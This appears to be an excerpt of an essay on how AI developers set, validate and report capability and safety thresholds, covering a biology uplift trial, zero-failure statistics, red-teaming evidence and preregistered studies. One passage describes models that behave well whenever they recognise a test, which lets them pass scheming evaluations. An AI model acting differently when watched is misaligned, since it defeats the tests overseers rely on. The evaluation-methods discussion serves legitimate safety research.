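The laboratory trial that Anthropic helped support comes closer to a real outcome, because it measured what people could do with AI. By early 2025, models outperformed specialists on some biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix failed experiments. Epoch AI, a research group, considered this test much more informative about real danger than other biology benchmarks, because it includes practical knowledge that textbooks leave out. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, experts averaged 22% on portions of the test, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own.

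AI also helped beginners answer such questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI scored 28% on the virology test, and novices with only the internet scored 5%. A developer could reasonably have taken these scores as a sign that AI would also help beginners do the work itself.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked in a real laboratory on harmless versions of the steps needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives and safety training but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included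 irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each participant was in.

| | With AI | Internet only | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | .33 |
| Growing cells | 69% | 55% | .06 |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% | .75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% | .19 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | .29 |
| All three core tasks (cells, DNA and virus) | 5.2% | 6.6% | .76 |

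The main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which four people with AI managed and five without it. Before the trial, specialists had predicted a success rate of 27%, and experienced forecasters had predicted 12%. If the specialists had been right, about 21 people with AI would have finished.

That result counts strongly against the forecast but only weakly against a smaller benefit. So few people finished that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. There were also signs that AI helped. People with AI grew cells successfully about six days sooner, and a larger share of people with AI than without it reached each of 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. In an analysis of all five tasks combined, which they had not planned in advance, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible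 range from 0.7 to 2.6.

After the study ended, Hong and colleagues lowered the cut for producing the virus to a fifth of its original value, because participants had received too little DNA to reach it. They based the new cut on what their own staff could achieve. Researchers can change a cut this late to get a better result, but Hong and colleagues did not yet know who had used AI, so they could not have chosen a value that favoured one group.

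The trial shows that a high benchmark score did not guarantee much practical help to beginners in mid-2025. It can't show whether models with higher scores help more than models with lower ones, because Hong and colleagues chose model families that did well on biology benchmarks, including the virology test, and blocked all others. A trial of whether the score predicts help would have to give some participants a model that had failed the benchmark. In this trial, people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, but they chose how much to use it, so this is weak evidence about the models.

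One explanation for the disappointing result is that laboratory work depends on skills that are hard to put into words. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But the models also gave bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Only 12 of them (21%) succeeded, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the practical stage was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

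The 29 may also have been better at laboratory work than the others, so correct advice might not have raised everyone's success rate to 41%. Still, the new count shows that many participants failed before their practical skills mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and answer poorly worded questions better, so a repeat of the trial might well find a larger benefit. SecureBio, which worked on the reanalysis with the research organisation RAND, has an interest in the result because it also developed the virology test.

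Benchmark results may predict later outcomes better when no beginner has to do the practical work. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave models tasks that included writing instructions for a laboratory robot, and every model did better than the median expert. In three experiments, a robot followed instructions from OpenAI's o4-mini and assembled the expected DNA each time. This is encouraging, but three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 37%, and the experiments covered only one model and one of the benchmark's three tasks.

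### Why such checks are scarce

Large trials take far longer than companies usually allow between finishing a model and releasing it. METR (2026), one of whose researchers worked on the laboratory trial, reports that the trial took four people more than a year and that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The $1.9 million cost was less of an obstacle, since one well-known biology benchmark cost about $2.9 million. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks, which companies could keep using for each new model in between.

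Companies can do smaller studies more quickly, but these are less informative. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one in which novices spent five hours planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, with help from either the company's Beam model or a competitor's. Nobody did any laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. Reflection's laboratory trials for more capable models are still at an early stage.

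There are also few models to study. Even if all 22 of Apollo's models had exceeded the scheming threshold and the precursor tests had caught every one, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 13%. With five such models, it could have been 45%. These figures hold only if the models are independent, but many share a developer, training data or an earlier version. If n models have an average correlation of ρ in whether a test misses them, they provide about as much information on the miss rate as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. Even with a correlation of .2, 22 models are equivalent to about four independent ones.

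The harms that matter most are rare, so researchers use substitutes such as a harmless virus or a simulated conflict. Suppose ten dangerous models are in use, and each has a 1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe in a given year. There is a 90% chance that the year passes without a catastrophe. After such a year, someone who had thought the models equally likely to be dangerous or harmless should lower the probability of danger only from 50% to about 47%.

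Thresholds can also change the outcome by triggering safeguards. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that Anthropic added stricter safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, after internal tests found that the model was better than earlier ones at advising novices on biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) describes the main protection against misuse as classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. A lack of recorded misuse after release therefore can't show whether the model would have been dangerous without these safeguards.

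Good safeguards can make an accurate test look worse than useless. For example, 10 of 20 models might be above a capability threshold, with eight of those 10 dangerous, and safeguards might prevent harm from seven of the eight.

| | 10 models above the threshold | 10 models below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Would do serious harm without extra safeguards | 8 | 2 |
| Do serious harm in practice | 1 | 2 |

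The threshold separated dangerous from harmless models well, since 80% of the models above it were dangerous, compared with 20% of those below. But only 10% of the models above it appear in the record of actual harm, compared with 20% of those below, so an analyst unaware of the safeguards would conclude that the models above the threshold were safer. The two dangerous models that the test missed still appear in the record because nobody gave them extra safeguards. A threshold's misses can therefore be easier to see in a record of harm than its correct warnings.

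The Air Forces could find out how low scorers would perform by training them. The AI equivalent, releasing some models above the threshold without safeguards, would be indefensible. Hong and colleagues instead switched off the models' safety classifiers in a supervised laboratory where the tasks were harmless. This is probably the best available approach, though it measures what a model enables people to do, not how many would misuse it.

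Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Recognition is plausible at least for public benchmarks, since every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce parts of some SWE-bench tasks or their solutions. Comparing one test with another would not reveal the problem. A model that behaved well whenever it noticed a test could score low on both Apollo's precursor tests and its scheming tests, which would look like a correct prediction.

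## Setting and reporting an AI threshold before the results are known

An AI developer has too few outcomes from past models to show which threshold is right. But before the next model's score is known, it can still decide how much risk would justify a safeguard, choose a test and a cut to match, and commit to them.

### A cut based on costs

The rule that doctors can use to decide when to treat a patient also works for safeguards. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, a the cost of adding a safeguard that turns out to be needless, and m the cost of missing a danger. The developer should add the safeguard when pm is larger than (1 − p)a, which rearranges to

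p > a / (a + m)

If a missed danger is 99 times as bad as a needless safeguard, the cut is 1 / (1 + 99), or 1%.

The cost m should include only the harm that the safeguard would have prevented, minus the safeguard's own cost. Suppose the safeguard costs 1 unit and a dangerous model without it does 100 units of harm. If the safeguard prevents all the harm, m is 99 and the cut is 1%. If it prevents only half, m is 49 and the cut rises to 2%, so the weaker safeguard is used on fewer models. The formula only compares releasing a model with the safeguard and releasing it without. When the safeguard is weak, the developer should also consider not releasing the model. That option has its own costs, so it needs its own cut.

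The cut also depends on who decides how bad each kind of error is. The developer pays for needless safeguards, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed danger. A company that counted only a tenth of that harm would set the cut in this example at 10% instead of 1%.

### From a score to a probability

The 1% in this rule is a probability of danger, which a benchmark doesn't measure. A model that answers 60% of biology questions correctly does not have a 60% chance of being dangerous. To turn a score into a probability, the developer needs to know how often dangerous models and harmless models each reach that score, and how likely danger was before the test.

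Suppose 90% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones would reach a test's threshold. The table gives the chance that a model is dangerous for two base rates.

| | Base rate 5% | Base rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Model at or above the test's cut | 19% | 33% |
| Model below the test's cut | 0.7% | 1.4% |

With a base rate of 5%, only models above the cut need safeguards. With a base rate of 10%, even a model below the cut has more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, so every model needs safeguards whatever its score. Nobody has measured these rates against real harm, so a developer has to estimate them. It should publish its estimates, because the same score can justify opposite decisions under different estimates.

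Most safety benchmarks don't grade how serious a failure is, which makes the conversion harder. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of 210 safety benchmarks relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 of the 210 graded severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their grades. They also found that 81% of the benchmarks tested only for risks that their designers had already defined, so a good score is weak evidence about unexpected ones.

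To show how a failure rate could be turned into a cost estimate, they used the example of copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model that failed on 0.6% of the relevant test requests. They assumed that about 1% of real queries are attempts of this kind, that 0.2% of violations lead to legal action, that a medium-sized service handles 3.6 million queries a year, and that the average award is about $31,600. Multiplying these figures gives a cost of roughly $14,000 a year. With a pessimistic damages figure of $2.9 million, the estimate rises to more than $1 million a year. The estimate is crude, but it states assumptions that a failure rate alone leaves out.

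The number of people who use a model can matter more than its score. Yu and colleagues tested how models respond to teenagers who have attempted suicide. An OpenAI model and an Anthropic model both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of cases, but the estimated harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as high because far more teenagers use it. Under a threshold based on the failure rate, the two models would count as equally safe.

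### Allowing for sampling error

A model that scores slightly above a pass mark may have a true score below it. Suppose a developer wants 95% confidence that a model's true score is above 75%. If the true score is exactly 75%, the standard error on a 200-question test is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 200), or 3.1 points. A one-sided 95% test requires a margin of 1.645 standard errors, or 5 points, so the model needs to score about 80%.

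| Questions | Standard error | Score needed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.1 points | 80% |
| 800 | 1.5 points | 77.5% |
| 3,200 | 0.8 points | 76.3% |

With this margin, good models will sometimes fail. A model with a true score of 80% has only about an even chance of reaching 80% on the 200-question test. If a developer tries 20 independent versions, the required score must rise to about 84% to keep the chance that any of them passes by luck to at most 5%.

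With a capability threshold, the margin goes below the threshold instead. If 75% is the level at which a model needs extra protection, the developer should add that protection unless the model scores below about 70%. Otherwise a dangerous model could score just under 75% by chance and go without the protection.

Researchers often leave out the margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

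### What a test without failures shows

Developers often report that a model produced no harmful responses in a safety test. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a 95% upper limit on p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. So after 300 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%. At that rate, 100,000 similar requests would produce about 1,000 failures.

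Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this rule to work out what red-teaming, or trying to make a model misbehave, can establish about safety. Testing with AdvBench, a common set of 520 harmful prompts, can at best put the upper limit on the failure rate at 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. The table shows how quickly this gets harder as failures become rarer.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 trials | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that the rate is lower | Clean trials needed if a wrong release is 100 times as costly as a needless delay |
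|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 29,956 | 92,097 |

The last column applies the cost-based cut. Kaur compares a model that fails at the stated rate with one that fails half as often, and assumes the two are equally likely before the test. The developer then needs enough trials without a failure to make the odds 100 to 1 in favour of the safer model. This is realistic for common failures but not for very rare ones. If the stated rate is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure would not halve the odds that the model fails at that rate.

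Kaur, who both defends and criticises benchmarks, argues that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single failure. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is less striking than it sounds, because a model with that failure rate should fail about five times in 520 trials, and a single failure would also count in the model's favour.

The rule also requires independent trials. If a tester writes ten versions of each of 30 prompts, and responses to versions of the same prompt have a correlation of .1, the 300 trials contain about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit then rises from 1% to about 1.9%. The failure rate can also be unclear if a report doesn't explain how it counted responses. In a document about its Claude 2 model, Anthropic reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts, but it sampled five responses to each prompt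 and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If a prompt counted when any of its five responses was harmful, the rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%.

A limit estimated from many independent trials still applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference is partly intentional, since most people don't ask chatbots for dangerous help. Real attacks would be a better comparison, but there is no large public collection of them.

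Skilled red-teaming can provide much more evidence per trial than a fixed list of prompts. In an example with rates invented by Kaur, a team of experts would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign reduces the odds of danger ninefold. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, a failed campaign reduces the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models, which is the test's sensitivity, is therefore not enough to judge a red team. Readers also need the specificity, the share of acceptable models against which the team fails. Developers could estimate the sensitivity by trying the same methods on a model known to have the dangerous ability, but they rarely report doing so.

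Kaur proposes four reforms:

- Developers should publicly register the harms, the failure rates they want to detect, the sampling plan and the decision rule before they decide on a release.
- They should report what a result supports, such as an upper limit of 1 in 174, instead of saying that they found no failures.
- Independent bodies should keep some test questions secret, since developers can tune their models to public ones.
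- Outside evaluators should check whether a test is good enough to support the developer's claim.

Developers could easily adopt the first two reforms because they already have the information. The other two need new institutions and money. None of the four would make very rare failures observable, and Kaur accepts that developers would have to rely on evidence other than benchmarks for those.

### A safety study registered in advance

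Registration is still unusual in AI safety research, but one large study shows how it can work. For *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), David Gringras tested whether safety scores change when software called a scaffold organises how a model works on a task. The study covered six leading models from February 2026 and four benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether models refuse the right requests. Each model answered the questions directly and through three scaffolds:

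- One let the model reason in steps and use simple tools.
- Another had a second copy of the model criticise the answer.
- The third, called map-reduce, split each question into parts, had the model answer them separately, and combined the results.

Before collecting data, Gringras registered the hypotheses, the main analysis and a margin of 2 points within which a scaffold would count as making no practical difference. In 60,112 scored responses, the average safety score was 75.9% for direct answers, 75.1% with tools and 75.0% with the critic. Both falls were statistically significant but within the margin. A reader can trust that judgement more because Gringras set the margin before seeing the results. Map-reduce scored 68.6%, 7.3 points below direct answers.

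The average hides large differences between models. With map-reduce, Claude Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers fell 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's rose 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. A developer with a 40% threshold for this benchmark would have passed Opus when it answered directly and failed it when it used map-reduce.

Part of the fall occurred because map-reduce usually dropped the multiple-choice options when it split up a question. When Gringras put them back, four models recovered between 40% and 91% of their losses, though Llama 4 recovered none. In a separate experiment, asking the same safety questions with and without answer options changed scores by about 5 to 20 points. On the bias questions, GPT-5.2 scored 90.0% with options and 99.2% without, so it would have passed a 95% threshold only without them. Different scoring methods for the two formats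 may explain some of the gap. The gap can be much larger than the 5-point margin for sampling error on a 200-question test, so a threshold needs to specify the format and the scaffold as well as the score.

Registration also made it harder to hide failed predictions. Gringras had predicted that scaffolds would not affect truthfulness, but map-reduce cut it from 83.5% to 64.2%. Gringras also predicted that the critic would make models refuse too many harmless requests, which the evidence did not confirm. The critic did reduce sycophancy by 2.1 points, as predicted.

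Gringras published a log of nine departures from the study's plan, four of which the final version had resolved. The others included a different statistical method, an extra model and a mistaken limit on the length of answers. The registered sycophancy questions turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so Gringras replaced them after some data collection had begun. In an earlier version of the paper, Gringras had judged refusals by keyword, although the plan required an AI judge. Returning to the registered method changed four of five exploratory findings, reversing two. Without a registered plan, nobody outside the study could have known that the keyword method was a departure.

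The results call for caution, partly because Gringras used Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the study, to build much of the testing software. Leaving that model out reduced the fall with map-reduce from 7.3 points to 5.6. The benchmarks also did not cover weapons, cyberattacks or scheming. The study couldn't establish whether a combined safety score is reliable, since the reliability estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.88. Gringras reasonably concludes that developers shouldn't base release decisions on a single score of this kind.

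### When a new model makes the test obsolete

A threshold fixed before testing can still fail if the next model differs greatly from the ones its designers had in mind. The model might score so high that the test no longer separates it from other strong models, or have an ability the test doesn't cover. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had largely stopped distinguishing between the best models. The share was 55% among benchmarks more than five years old and 43% among those less than two years old, so using a recent test doesn't offer much protection.

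People who set thresholds disagree about how to do it. Some want a fixed cut, some want a cut that can change as long as every change is public, and some want to derive common thresholds from estimates of expected harm.

The best argument for a fixed cut is that nobody can adjust it to suit a model's results. Catapang (2026), in *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, proposes automatic checks at each stage of AI development and argues that adjusting their thresholds after seeing outcomes would introduce selection bias. The proposal therefore includes a plan, written in advance, for measuring how often the checks block safe systems and let risky ones through, but no results yet. Outsiders can also verify a fixed cut easily, and competitors can see that everyone is following the same rule.

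Anterola and colleagues propose a cut of this kind for cyberattacks. A model would need stronger safeguards if it completed a 32-step simulated attack at least once in a number of attempts announced beforehand, with a fixed computing budget and fixed software. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 have both completed this attack. They prefer this cut to one such as a 5% success rate because the first success marks a clear change. To guard against noise, they also require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to be above zero. With their method, a single success always puts the limit above zero, so this requirement has no effect.

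Whether a model crosses the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Anterola and colleagues list models that failed all 10 attempts as having a success rate below 5%, but 10 failures are compatible with a rate as high as 26%. The rule should set a minimum number of attempts, because a company could otherwise avoid crossing the threshold by making only a few.

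The fixed cut still keeps safeguards on models that complete the simulated attack every time, but it can't show whether later models have become more dangerous and need stronger safeguards. A fixed safety threshold fails in a worse way, because an old test of refusals that every new model passes will also clear any that are vulnerable to new kinds of attack. Neither type of fixed cut covers an ability that the test never measured.

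Supporters of a revisable cut can point out that cuts will need revising because nobody can list every future danger in advance. Yu and colleagues recommend continually recalibrating benchmarks and recording the exact version of each test, model and scoring method. Catapang also wants a review whenever a model's abilities or uses change. The log of departures in *Safety Under Scaffolding* shows that a researcher can change a plan openly without making the original worthless.

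A revisable cut works better when a test becomes obsolete, because the developer can replace it. But the developer already knows the new model's score and can choose a replacement that the model passes. A public log makes this visible but doesn't prevent it, as Anthropic's published revisions showed. A stronger rule would apply each new cut only to models that nobody has tested yet, so the model that made the old test obsolete would stay under the old cut.

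The developer should also run older models on both tests. If models that scored about 75% on the old test score about 40% on the new one, a cut of 40% keeps roughly the same standard, though the comparison can't show that the standard was right. A developer who chose 60% would be loosening a capability threshold and should have to explain why.

The argument for estimating expected harm is that a threshold should depend on the danger, regardless of which test measures it. Expected harm also gives companies with differently worded thresholds a common unit. Anterola and colleagues estimated that giving the public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year to the damage from cybercrime. They compared this with $1 billion, a figure California law uses to define a catastrophe. To stay below it, a developer would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of what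 public access would create. Estimating harm also allows a developer to assess the same model differently depending on who can use it, which a test-score cutoff alone doesn't allow.

The numbers are very uncertain. The estimate assumes that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, but the plausible range is $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range alone would put the result anywhere from about $14 billion to $136 billion. The researchers chose many of the other inputs, including how much restricted access reduces harm, and they left out the help that AI gives defenders. The California figure is for a single incident, not a year's total. Nearly three quarters of the estimated harm comes from common crimes such as phishing, where defenders may benefit most from AI. Even if defensive AI offset all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

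An expected-harm threshold still applies when a test becomes obsolete, because the limit on harm stays the same while researchers look for a better test. But the estimate of harm then depends more on judgement. If a model completes every simulated attack, researchers can no longer use the test to estimate how much more likely the next model is to succeed against real targets. In biology, Anterola and colleagues could not set a usable threshold. No existing test was hard enough, independently validated and broad enough to cover a whole attack, and there have been too few real attacks to check the estimates against.

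They did not use the $68 billion estimate to set their cyber threshold either. They say that the trigger, a first complete success, would stand even if the harm figures changed. Their threshold for automated AI research is based on the rate of progress, not on estimated harm. It is met if a company's models improve at least five times as fast as their earlier trend over at least three months, as measured by an index that combines many benchmarks. Mythos Preview reached about 2.7 times the trend. Researchers can add harder benchmarks as models master the old ones, so the index is less likely to become obsolete, but the choice of new benchmarks could affect the result.

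These approaches work better together. Estimates of harm are too uncertain to decide individual cases, but they can help people choose a cut and see which assumptions matter. The cut should stay fixed for the next model. If that model makes the test obsolete, the developer should apply the old cut to it, announce that the test has expired, and set a new test for later models. The developer should say beforehand when a test will count as expired, such as when several models score above 90%. Until a replacement is ready, it should treat new models as having crossed an expired capability threshold, and should not accept a pass on an expired safety test as evidence of safety. This would sometimes mean needless safeguards or a delayed release, but it would give the developer a reason to prepare the next test early.

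### What to report

Kaur's template for reporting a test without failures has 22 entries. A shorter list would be enough for readers to judge most claims about a threshold:

- Which models the developer tested, with their versions, scaffolds, question formats and computing budgets, and whether their safeguards were on. The list should include models that the developer tested but did not release.
- Every attempt, including private versions and repeated runs, with the number of successes and failures as well as the percentage.
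- When the developer set the cut, what it already knew about the models' scores, how it weighed the two kinds of mistake, and every later change.
- Results on both sides of the cut. If nobody followed up the models below it, or if safeguards may have prevented harm by those above it, the developer should say so.
- A check of the unchanged cut on new models that played no part in choosing it, published whatever the result.
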